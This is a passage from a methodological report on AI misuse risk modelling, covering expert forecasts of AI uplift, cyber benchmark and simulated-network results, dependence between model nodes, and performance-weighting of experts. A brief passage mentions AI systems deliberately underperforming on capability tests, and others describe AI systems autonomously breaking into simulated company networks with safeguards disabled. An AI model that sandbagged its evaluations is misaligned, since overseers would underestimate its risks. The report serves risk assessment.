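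Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict these results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off at 30% and 40%. This is a reason to be cautious about any node whose value depends on experts guessing how much a capable system would help beginners, though the AI systems in the trial are now well over a year old.

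After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters estimated how likely a human-caused outbreak would be in 2028 if a repeat of the trial with newer AI systems went differently. They counted any outbreak that caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage:

| Success rate with AI in the new trial | Median chance of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

This is a capability mapping with three levels, and a straight line through the first two gives a risk of 0.5% at a success rate of 15%. A tenfold increase in laboratory success raises the risk only about fourfold, which makes sense if skill is one obstacle among several. The trial is a better indicator than a written test because forecasters don't have to guess whether correct answers turn into successful laboratory work. They still have to judge who would attempt an attack and what would happen next.

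### How a score changes beliefs about the wider world

When experts learn that an AI system has passed a hard test, they may also revise their estimates of things the system doesn't cause. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each criminal group will make 30 attempts a year, because it will have many other AI tools. If it is slow, each group will make 20. A new system has an 80% chance of passing the test if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow.

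If the system passes, the chance that progress is fast rises to 80%, and the expected number of attempts per group is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28. If it fails, the expected number is 22. In the invented model, each additional attempt per group adds $2 million in harm a year, so the two estimates differ by $12 million a year. The tested system doesn't cause this difference, so keeping it off the market wouldn't prevent any of that harm.

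The $12 million belongs in a forecast of next year's damage, because the test result is evidence about the year ahead, but not in a decision about whether to release the system. For that decision, the question should be only about what changes when attackers can use this system, with the year, companies' defenses and all other AI systems held fixed.

Evaluations can also change the baseline. Active Site's internet-only group did worse than forecasters expected, which is evidence that the laboratory work is harder for novices than the forecasters had thought, with or without AI. In the malware pilot, one expert instead used real-world evidence to inform the estimate for a node. AI systems could already solve the easiest puzzle, so the expert reasoned that if this ability helped criminals a lot, its effects should already have been visible. This check works only for capability levels that AI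 systems have already reached.

### When AI systems outgrow the indicator

In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025, and its Mythos model later became the first to complete every task, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Cybench therefore no longer meets the requirement that the best systems score well below the maximum. It can't distinguish between systems that solve every task, so the risk model gives them all the same values.

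Extending the curve doesn't solve this. Cybench's longest task took the fastest human team 24 hours. A straight line through Panel A's last two answers would give a system at that level a 244% chance of success, and using the logarithm of time would still give 137%. A curve that can't exceed 100%, fitted to the logarithms of time and of the odds, gives 98% for Panel A and 64% for Panel B, but the experts' answers give no reason to prefer that curve to another.

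A perfect score may also overstate a system's ability if its developer trained it on the test's tasks or similar ones. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's figures for a test of exploiting software flaws. The system scored 100% on the original test but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, but the original score was still a poor predictor of performance on them.

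When this happens, the modeler can keep the old levels for weaker systems, including many that people can download. If defenses stay the same, the value at the top level becomes a minimum for anything more capable. Adding new levels requires a harder test and a new round of questions, and at least a few AI systems should take both tests to show where the old and new levels overlap.

### What a simulated company network adds

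AISI moved from puzzles to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI system tries to break into. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that puzzles are too simple and unrealistic to test advanced systems and represent defensive monitoring poorly.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest range so far. An earlier range, The Last Ones, imitated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. Both Astra systems broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

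This is much better evidence than a puzzle score for an expert estimating an attack chain, because it shows that the system can connect many steps in one network. Panel B's main doubt about the puzzles was that they didn't show this. If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 give a 95% lower bound of about 78% on the system's success rate in that network. An expert who estimated three steps at 0.8 each would get 0.51 for the same chain, so the result can reveal when multiplying the step estimates gives too low a probability.

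The 78% applies only to Zero Energy under the conditions of the test. AISI had turned off the systems' safeguards against cyber misuse. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If a security team would catch half of such intrusions before any damage, the bound falls to 39%. The test provides no evidence about whether "half" is right, or about the risk model's frequencies or damages.

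Real companies may also change their defenses in response. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now. A question based on the result should therefore describe the defenders as carefully as the AI system: "Of 1,000 attempts by criminals with full use of this system, against companies with Zero Energy's security controls and a team that responds to alerts within an hour, how many would succeed?" Both Astra systems solved the range every time, so it is already too easy to show which of them is more capable.

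## Allowing for dependence between nodes and between experts

The simplest way to simulate a risk model is to draw each node's value separately, so that a high draw for one node makes a high draw for another no more likely. That is correct only if the nodes, and the experts' errors about them, have nothing to do with one another. Three kinds of dependence can make it wrong, and each needs a different remedy:

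| What depends on what | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One event on another | An attacker with an administrator's account spreads more easily | Ask for each probability given the earlier events |
| One expert's errors about different nodes | An expert who overrates companies' defenses puts both access and spreading too low | Draw the values together |
| Different experts' errors about the same node | Nine experts rely on the same misleading report | Treat the panel as fewer than nine independent experts |

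Conditional questions deal with most, but not all, of the dependence between events in an attack chain. Because Murray and colleagues count each step as either a success or a failure, an intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts as a full success, even though the traces may make later steps harder. They also don't link the number of groups to the success rate, although they say a higher rate could attract more attackers. Suppose the success rate in the invented ransomware model is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, with 60 groups at the lower rate and 140 at the higher. Average annual damage is then $48 million, whereas using the average rate and the average number of groups gives $40 million.

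### When one error affects several steps

Even with perfectly worded conditional questions, multiplying an expert's mean probabilities can give the wrong answer when the same uncertainty affects several steps. Suppose two steps each succeed independently with the same unknown probability p, and an expert thinks p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. The mean of p is 0.4, so multiplying the means gives a 0.16 chance that both steps succeed. But the chance is 0.04 if p is 0.2 and 0.36 if p is 0.6, which averages to 0.20.

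The difference is the variance of p. If m is the mean of p, the variance is the average of (p − m)². Expanding the square gives

variance of p = mean of p² − m²,

and therefore

mean of p² = m² + variance of p.

In the example, the variance is 0.04, which is the difference between 0.16 and 0.20. A variance can't be negative, so treating the steps as independent gives a mean that is too low whenever the expert is unsure of a rate the steps share.

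Nuclear engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. Choi (2018), in *An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution*, illustrates it with two identical valves that must both fail before a system fails. Engineers estimate both failure rates from the same records, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other.

The effect can be very large for rare failures. Engineers often describe a small failure probability p with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(10)/1.645 ≈ 1.4. For a lognormal distribution, the mean of p² is e^(σ²) times the squared mean of p, which is a factor of about 7.1 here. With a median of 0.001, the average chance that both valves fail is about 50 in a million, but treating them as independent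 gives 7 in a million. With three such valves, assuming independence understates the chance that all of them fail by a factor of about 360.

Attack steps can't produce errors of that size as easily, because they are much more likely to succeed than valves are to fail. A probability can't exceed 1, so p² is never greater than p, and the error for two steps is at most a factor of 1/m, where m is the mean of p. If m is 0.5, allowing for the shared uncertainty can at most double the product. A sevenfold error requires m to be below about 0.14.

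Smaller errors still add up along a chain. Suppose the nine steps in the published ransomware model share one uncertain success rate, which has a beta distribution with a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average chance of completing the chain is then 0.111, not the 0.067 obtained by raising the mean to the ninth power, so the estimate of annual damage should be two-thirds higher.

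Evidence from nuclear power might suggest that modelers can ignore dependence. According to EPRI, a research organization for the electric power industry, accounting for dependence raised the estimated frequency of reactor core damage by less than 10% in several models. In Choi's example, a reactor model with 24,083 combinations of failures, the increase was 0.9%. Random variation between simulations of 100,000 draws each was larger, with results from 3% below the exact answer to 4% above it.

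But a reactor model adds up thousands of combinations, and only 3,641 of those in Choi's example contained failures with a shared rate. EPRI calculates how much of the total risk such combinations can contribute before the total changes by 10%. For two failures with a shared rate, the limit is about 2% if the rate's 95th percentile is ten times its median, and about 18% if it is three times the median. EPRI also warns of large effects in particular accidents, such as two valves rupturing together. An attack chain is a single combination that contributes all of its model's risk, so the small effects in reactor models give little reason to expect small effects in an attack chain.

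### Three ways to draw values together

**Joint sampling** uses a single draw for all nodes that share a rate. Each run of the simulation draws one failure rate and applies it to both valves. Choi reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends this for identical components. It assumes that the nodes' errors are exactly the same, which is too strong for access and spreading. Murray and colleagues use a looser version, taking all the values in a run from one expert but drawing each value separately from that expert's ranges.

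**A common parent** is a node for a cause that other nodes share, such as the attacker's skill. The expert gives each step's probability separately for skilled and unskilled attackers, and the simulation draws the skill level before the steps. Murray and colleagues prefer this method when the modeler can identify the cause. It makes the reason for the dependence explicit, so other experts can dispute that reason, but it enlarges the conditional probability tables.

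**A copula** is a function that joins separate distributions with a chosen correlation. It is useful when the modeler expects two nodes to rise together but can't name one cause. To link attempts per group with damage per success, for example, the computer:

1. draws two numbers from bell curves with the chosen correlation
2. converts each number to a percentile, such as the 80th and the 70th
3. takes the 80th percentile of the expert's distribution for attempts and the 70th percentile of the distribution for damage.

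Each node keeps its own distribution, and only the pairing of high and low values changes. Touzet and colleagues describe copulas as flexible but mathematically advanced, and say that choosing the right one can be difficult.

With any of these methods, a modeler can count the same dependence twice. If an expert says that 40% of attackers with access go on to spread, that figure should already reflect that attackers who gain access are more skilled than average. Adding a correlation for skill would raise the total a second time. The correlation should cover only the expert's uncertainty about the rates, unless the modeler adds a node for skill and repeats the questions for each skill level.

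### Asking an expert for a correlation

Few people can say what a correlation of 0.5 between two of their own uncertainties would mean. A conditional question is more concrete: "Suppose you learned that groups make more attempts than your median estimate. How likely is it that damage per success is also above your median?" An expert who sees no connection should answer 50%. If the modeler uses the bell-curve copula described above, an answer of P implies

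correlation = sin(π × (P − 0.5)),

with the angle in radians. An answer of 67% gives a correlation of about 0.5. The result is sensitive to small changes, since 60% gives 0.31 and 75% gives 0.71.

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) studied how well people judge dependence between variables. Its two experiments compared six methods, which *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) lists. The methods were rating the strength of a relationship, stating a correlation, and estimating one of several probabilities, including a conditional one. Correlations that people stated directly varied less than those the researchers calculated from other answers. Training in a method and experience with the variables helped somewhat, and averaging the results of several methods could improve performance.

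A modeler could therefore ask for the correlation both ways and average the answers. If the conditional answer implies 0.5 and the expert directly states 0.3, the average is 0.4. A larger gap would be a reason to discuss the question again. Experts may not have the benefit of experience in AI risk, because nobody has watched attempts and damage vary across many levels of AI capability.

### Whether 45 correlations are too many

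A model with n quantities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the ten quantities in the published ransomware model form 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues left copulas out for simplicity. SaferAI was also concerned that experts would have to estimate the extra numbers, and that poor estimates might do more harm than good.

Another 45 questions would nearly double the 50 that each expert already had to answer, and asking the new questions separately for each level of AI capability would add 225. An expert's answers might also contradict one another. If access has a correlation of 0.9 with spreading, and spreading has a correlation of 0.9 with locking data, the correlation between access and locking data must be at least 0.62. If an expert answered 0.3 for that pair, the three correlations could not all be true.

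But a modeler doesn't need all 45. If one shared factor, such as the strength of companies' defenses, explains the dependence, the expert can give the correlation of each of the ten quantities with that factor. Multiplying any two of these correlations gives the correlation for that pair. For example, two quantities that each have a correlation of 0.7 with the factor have a correlation of 0.49 with each other.

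Most pairs also have little effect on the total. For two quantities with means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation ρ,

mean of the product = m₁m₂ + ρs₁s₂.

With a correlation of 0.5 and invented standard deviations, single pairs in the small ransomware model have these effects:

| Pair | Means | Standard deviations | Increase in annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and spreading | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.1 | $1 million |
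| Spreading and locking data | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.1 | $1 million |
| Attempts and damage | 20 and $200,000 | 15 and $200,000 | $15 million |

Attempts and damage matter most because the expert is least sure of them. One question about that pair would be more useful than dozens about attack steps.

Leaving 45 questions out of an already exhausting questionnaire was sensible, but setting every correlation to zero is also an estimate, and probably a poor one for some pairs. The modeler can first run the simulation with correlations of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, which takes none of the experts' time, and then ask them only about the pairs whose correlation substantially changes the total.

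### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Averaging several experts' answers reduces error because some guess too high and others too low. It can't remove an error that they all share. Suppose n experts have no consistent tendency to answer too high or too low, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

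variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²)/n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The average of k independent experts would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

k = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With nine experts and a correlation of 0.5, k = 9/5 = 1.8. As n grows, k approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand such experts would be worth fewer than two independent ones:

| Correlation between errors | Nine experts are worth | Upper limit for any panel |
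|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | None |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem mainly for normally distributed errors. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the precision such sources can provide is limited.

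The formula is a simplification, because experts differ in accuracy and some pairs have more in common than others. Experts from the same profession are likely to have more in common, which is also a reason to recruit from several professions. Suppose a panel has three security practitioners, three criminologists and three loss adjusters, with a correlation of 0.6 within each profession and 0.2 between professions. The panel is worth about 2.6 independent experts, compared with 1.6 if all nine came from one profession.

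### Why AI experts' errors are likely to overlap

Experts can make the same errors because they have the same information. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyzes this situation. AI risk specialists read many of the same benchmark results and incident reports, and the nine ransomware experts also worked from the same background material.

Suppose each expert bases an estimate on five equally reliable pieces of evidence, four that all the experts have seen and one from personal experience. The correlation between any two experts' errors is then 4/5 = 0.8. The average of nine such experts' estimates is about as precise as one estimate based on six pieces of evidence, so it is only slightly better than a single expert's. An analyst who collected all 13 distinct pieces of evidence from the panel and weighted them equally could cut the error variance of that average by more than half. This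 is a good reason to ask experts for their evidence as well as their estimates.

Discussion spreads private evidence around the panel, but it also tends to raise the correlation. Suppose half the variance of each expert's error comes from information they all share and half from the expert's own mistakes. If discussion reduces the variance from their own mistakes by 60%, the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.71, and the effective number of experts falls from 1.8 to 1.3. The panel's average still becomes slightly more accurate, because each expert has improved. The effective number compares a panel with one of its own members, so it can't show whether discussion was worthwhile. (Several personas run on one language model may share even more of their errors.)

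The analyst can't detect this correlation from the experts' answers to a single question. If all nine are too high by the same amount, their answers will agree perfectly. To measure the correlation, the analyst needs many seed questions, to check whether the experts tend to overestimate the same answers. If two experts' errors on ten seed questions have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9.

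Such uncertainty matters because *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* shows that the combined distribution can be quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. Suppose each expert's typical error is 10 percentage points. The average of nine experts' estimates then has a typical error of 3.3 points if their errors are independent and 7.5 points if the correlation between errors is 0.5. Without good seed data, an analyst could report the result for several correlations rather than assume independence.

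### Chains, alternative routes and very bad years

In a chain of required steps, the most damaging mistake is usually to ignore dependence between the events themselves. In the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers, that mistake cut the estimate from 33% to 13%. Once the conditional probabilities are right, the next most important issue is an expert's tendency to err in the same direction on different steps, especially if there are many steps and the expert is very unsure of each.

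Dependence has the opposite effect when any one of several routes is enough. Suppose an attacker can try two routes, each with an average success rate of 0.3. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. But if each route's rate is 0.5 at the weakly defended half of companies and 0.1 at the well-defended half, the chance is (0.75 + 0.19)/2 = 0.47. The second route adds less because it tends to fail at the same companies as the first. Adding the strength of defenses as a common parent would correct both this overestimate and the underestimate in a chain.

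The most extreme totals are most vulnerable to an error that affects many values or scenarios at once. Murray and colleagues give the example of tests that fail to reveal everything an AI system can do, because the testers didn't try hard enough or the system deliberately underperformed. They expect the probability of this error would outweigh every other parameter if a model included it.

Suppose nine attack scenarios each cause $100 million in annual damage if the tests are accurate and $300 million if they understate the system's abilities, and the chance that they understate them is 10%. The average total is $1.08 billion whether or not the scenarios share the error. But the chance that the total is $2.7 billion is 10% if they share it and one in a billion if the modeler treats the nine errors as independent.

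Losses can also cluster within a year, for example when attackers exploit a flaw in software that thousands of companies use. A copula can represent this clustering, but the result depends on the copula chosen. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, if one loss is among its worst 1%, the other has about a 13% chance of being among its own worst 1%. That chance falls toward zero for more extreme losses. Under a t copula with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom (a setting that controls how often extremes coincide), the chance levels off at about 25%.

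Experts can hardly judge that difference from experience. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance methods to AI services, notes that there are no historical data on AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. The paper proposes using similar events instead, such as cloud outages and attacks through software suppliers. A modeler can at least run both copulas and report how far apart the worst totals are.

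## Weighting experts equally or by past performance

Suppose three experts estimate how many attacks each criminal group attempts in a year, and their medians are 20, 30 and 80. In the invented ransomware model, each attempt per group adds $2 million to annual damage, so the total depends heavily on how much weight the third expert gets. The analyst can weight the experts equally or by past performance. To weight them by performance, the analyst first scores them on seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, and then gives more weight to those who do well.

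Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the best-known scoring method, the classical model, in 1988. It is named after classical statistics because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis to test.

### How the classical model scores an expert

For every question, experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three numbers create four intervals. If an expert's percentiles are right, the true values should fall in the four intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how the calibration score measures departures from that pattern. With M seed questions, the analyst calculates

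statistic = 2M × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals,

where s is the share of true values that fell in an interval and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for tests of this kind.

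With 20 seed questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with exactly those counts has a statistic of zero and a score of 1. For an expert with five true values in each interval, every s is 0.25, and

statistic = 40 × (2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.45)) ≈ 20.4.

| Expert | True values in each interval | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
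| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.1 | 0.105 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

Expert C's 90% ranges missed half the true values. Such overconfidence is common. Among 322 experts in real studies from before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05.

Small differences between good scores mean little. With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require 4.5 true values to fall in one interval. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers to ten questions, except that four of one expert's medians happened to equal the true values. The counting rule puts such ties in the lower interval, so that expert scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good.

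An expert could achieve good calibration with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score, which rewards concentrated answers:

information = the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four intervals,

where r is the interval's share of the full range of values under consideration. That range usually runs from the lowest 5th percentile any expert gave to the highest 95th, plus 10% of the distance between them at each end. (For a seed question, it also has to include the true value.) On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. The analyst averages these scores over the seed questions.

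An expert's combined score is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. The expert's weight is proportional to this combined score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, the analyst can try each expert's calibration score and keep the one that gives the pooled answers the highest combined score on the seed questions.

### What the weights do to one node

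Suppose experts A, B and C have average information scores of 1, 1.5 and 2.5, and the cutoff is 0.05. Expert A's product is 1, and B's is 0.105 × 1.5 ≈ 0.16. C falls below the cutoff, but even without one, C's product would be only about 0.0003, despite having the narrowest ranges. For attempts per group, the weights are:

| Expert | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | Mean | Equal weight | Performance weight |
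|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 40 | 24 | 33% | 86% |
| B | 15, 30, 60 | 35 | 33% | 14% |
| C | 70, 80, 90 | 79 | 33% | 0% |

Equal weights give a pooled mean of 46 attempts, with a 90% range from 11 to 88, and annual damage of $92 million. Performance weights give a mean of 25, with a range from 10 to 55, and damage of $51 million. The seed questions show that C's ranges are usually too narrow, but not whether C is wrong about this node.

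The weights can also be sensitive to a single question. If one of B's true values had fallen in the second interval instead of the first, B's calibration score would have been 0.27, and B's weight would have doubled to 28%. The total would have changed only to $54 million, because A and B roughly agree.

A variant called item weights uses each expert's information score on the specific question instead of the average. B's range for attempts is wide, so B's weight would fall to 6%. This lets experts reduce their own influence on questions they know little about, provided they realize how little they know.

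An expert given zero weight can still affect the result by widening the full range. Hanea and Nane cite a study of ice sheets in which removing one such expert from the panel lowered the pooled calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

### Tests on questions that did not set the weights

Performance weighting nearly always beats equal weighting in sample, meaning on the same seed questions used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that it did so in 32 of 33 studies. But the weights were chosen to fit those questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs out of sample, on other questions, and whether it rewards experts for reporting their honest beliefs about each question. Cooke (2008) called out-of-sample performance the most important issue Clemen had raised.

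Researchers can rarely observe the quantities a study was meant to estimate, so they set the weights with some seed questions and test them on the rest. The main results, counting the studies in which performance weighting had the higher combined score, are:

| Test | Method | Performance weighting ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | Leave out one question at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2014 | Try every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
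| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | Set weights with 80% of the questions | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020 | Set weights with 80% of the questions | 42 of 49 studies |

The first two rows come from Colson and Cooke's review. The last comes from Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, and its 49 studies include the 33 in the row above. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win at least nine of 14 studies about 21% of the time, so Clemen's result is weak evidence about which is better. Colson and Cooke's review also describes two tests by Lin and Cheng, who found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies but no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke question the software used in those tests because some of its values differ from published ones.

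They also argue that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If weights depend on how well each expert predicted the tosses, the experts get equal weight and the pooled chance of heads is 50%. But if one of the tails is left out, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pooled chance of tails falls to 32%. The pool is then scored on the omitted tail. Leaving out any toss likewise shifts weight toward the expert who gave its outcome the lower probability.

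### Better calibrated or just narrower

Performance weighting won on the combined score because its ranges were narrower. Its average out-of-sample calibration score in the 49 studies was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, its information score was about double that of equal weighting, which Cooke and colleagues equate with roughly halving the width of the 90% range. They consider this a good trade-off, since even a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5 on calibration.

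However, the tests are small, which favors narrow ranges. If a study uses eight of its ten seed questions to set the weights, only two remain for the test. A pool whose 90% range misses one of those two still gets a calibration score of about 0.19. Colson and Cooke reply that small tests affect both methods equally. But a test that can hardly detect overconfidence shrinks the difference between the methods' calibration scores without shrinking the difference between their information scores.

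The evidence on best guesses is more direct. Eggstaff and colleagues made 75 million out-of-sample predictions, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of them. Many of these predictions reuse the same questions and experts, so there are far fewer independent tests. Figures from Cooke and colleagues imply that performance weighting reduced the typical error of the median by about 12% compared with equal weighting, though this comparison appears to be in sample.

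Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that unequal weights are unlikely to help much, because reliable and valid measures of expertise are hard to construct. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Cooke and colleagues later used those data to test whether differences in experts' performance are just luck. They randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel, which should not affect the results if nobody is consistently better. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance could explain. This is strong evidence that some experts are better at answering a given study's seed questions, but it doesn't show that they would be better on another subject.

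Cooke invented the method and helped write the two most recent tests, although the data are public. The gain also varies widely between studies. In the 49 studies, performance weighting's combined score was 2.1 times that of equal weighting where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times where it was lower. In one of Colson and Cooke's studies, performance weighting scored 0.61 in sample, compared with 0.36 for equal weighting. Out of sample, with weights based on 80% of the questions, it scored less than half as well as equal weighting. An analyst can run this out-of-sample check on any panel before choosing the weights.

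### Seed questions for AI risk

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions about future results in the experts' own field. They also accept past results that the experts can't know and future results in a neighboring field. Seed questions should have the same format as the real ones and require judgment rather than memory. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions when a study has up to 35 real questions. The background material must not contain the answers to the seed questions.

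The standard method also requires questions whose answers lie on a continuous scale, or close to one, such as "How many of 1,000 attempts would succeed?" It can't use yes-or-no questions such as "Will criminals use AI in a major attack this year?", and a version of the model that could would need many more questions.

**Unpublished benchmark results** are the easiest to collect. Before releasing a result, an evaluator could ask experts what percentage of a set of hacking tasks a system solved. Lorenz and Fritz tested language models in a similar way, hiding one result at a time from tables of benchmark results that covered 20 AI systems on Cybench, 23 on CyberGym, and ten on three kinds of BountyBench task. Human experts could look up published results like these, so they need to be tested on new ones.

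An expert's errors on benchmark questions tend to be correlated, but the calibration score assumes that outcomes are independent. If AI progress is faster than expected, for example, an expert may underestimate every result. If all 20 true values are above the expert's medians and 18 are still inside the 90% ranges, the coverage is exactly right, yet the calibration score is about 0.000004. An analyst should therefore use several benchmarks and different kinds of question. Tests that the newest systems solve completely are also poor seed questions, because every expert will know to answer close to 100%.

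**Incident counts and losses** are closer to the frequency and damage nodes. Experts could estimate how many ransomware complaints the FBI will list in its next annual report, or the median claim in an insurer's unpublished records. But official figures cover only what victims report, so an expert could predict them well by knowing how an agency counts complaints, without knowing how many attacks occur. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper noted that damage estimates vary widely between sources, so each question has to name the source that will be used to score the answers.

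Seed questions about **trial outcomes** come closest to uplift. They could reveal that specialists misjudge beginners, as the virologists did in Active Site's laboratory trial. But one trial answers only a few questions, and a single surprise, such as unexpectedly difficult laboratory work, can affect them all.

### Whether skill carries over to unobserved harms

The out-of-sample tests use questions from the same study, usually about one subject. A risk modeler needs experts' skill at predicting benchmark scores or complaint counts to carry over to predicting attacks that nobody has seen. Hanea and Nane say researchers don't yet know how well experts extend their knowledge to neighboring fields. They cite two studies in which people who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities.

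Some of an expert's skill on seed questions probably carries over to questions about AI risk. An expert whose ranges miss half the true values on 20 varied questions is probably overconfident about ransomware too. Knowledge carries over less, since someone who predicts benchmark results accurately may know nothing about how criminals choose victims. Seed questions also can't test judgment about a catastrophe that has never happened.

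A modeler can test part of this by scoring experts separately on benchmark questions and incident questions and checking whether the same experts do well on both. A panel of nine gives only a rough answer, so pooling results from several studies would be more informative.

Using the same weights for every node is also hard to justify. If benchmark questions gave an AI evaluator 86% of the weight, the evaluator would also largely determine the estimate of damage per attack, which loss adjusters know more about. Hanea and Nane suggest balancing the seed questions across fields or, if resources allow, using separate panels with their own questions. With 15 seed questions each for attack steps, frequencies and damage, the experts in the published ransomware study would have had to answer 45 seed questions on top of their 50 real ones.

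Using separate weights for each node would also conflict with the simulation that Murray and colleagues ran, which uses one expert per run. The computer would have to pick a new expert partway through a run, which would mix different experts' views. A single set of weights is easy to add because it only changes how often the computer picks each expert.

### What AI risk studies have done

Murray and colleagues picked the expert for each run uniformly at random, so each of the nine experts supplied about 11% of the runs. In their earlier malware pilot, they averaged the experts' answers, and the biological risk surveys reported medians. Lorenz and Fritz also used means and medians, and when they repeated a study of sea-level rise, they chose the equal-weight version of Cooke's method.

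Computer security offers a precedent for this kind of structured judgment. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) lists a 2012 paper on quantifying information security risks.

Adding performance weights to the ransomware study would have required seed questions and answers in a different format. The analyst would have had to ask for fixed percentiles or convert the experts' modes and self-chosen confidence levels into them, and mistakes in the conversion could make a well-calibrated expert look overconfident.

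### When each choice is defensible

Performance weights are defensible for a group of nodes when:

- the panel has answered at least 15 varied seed questions from the same field, in the same format as the real ones
- at least one expert, and preferably several, has a calibration score above 0.05
- the weights beat equal weighting on held-out questions from that panel, without a large loss of calibration
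- removing any one expert or seed question leaves the risk estimate roughly the same.

Equal weights are the better default when the only seed questions concern a different subject, or when the nodes span several professions and there are too few questions for each. They are also safer when everybody scores badly. If the best calibration score on a panel is 0.0001 and the others are far lower, performance weighting may give nearly all the weight to one badly calibrated person. Hanea and Nane say that experience since 1991 favors equal weights in such cases.

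The analyst can also use the seed questions only to screen out experts who score below 0.05, and weight the rest equally. This avoids relying on the difference between a score of 0.4 and one of 0.8. In the example, A and B would each get half the weight, and annual damage would be $59 million. The tests above didn't cover this compromise, so it needs its own check on held-out questions.

The choice also depends on how people will use the estimate. Narrower ranges help when choosing between two defenses with similar average benefits, but they are more dangerous when a regulator wants to know how bad the damage could plausibly be. In the example, the 95th percentile for attempts is 88 with equal weights and 55 with performance weights. With the other nodes at their best guesses, these correspond to $176 million and $110 million a year. If a risk threshold lies between them, the modeler should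 report both results and explain why expert C received no weight.

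## Combining experts before or after running the model

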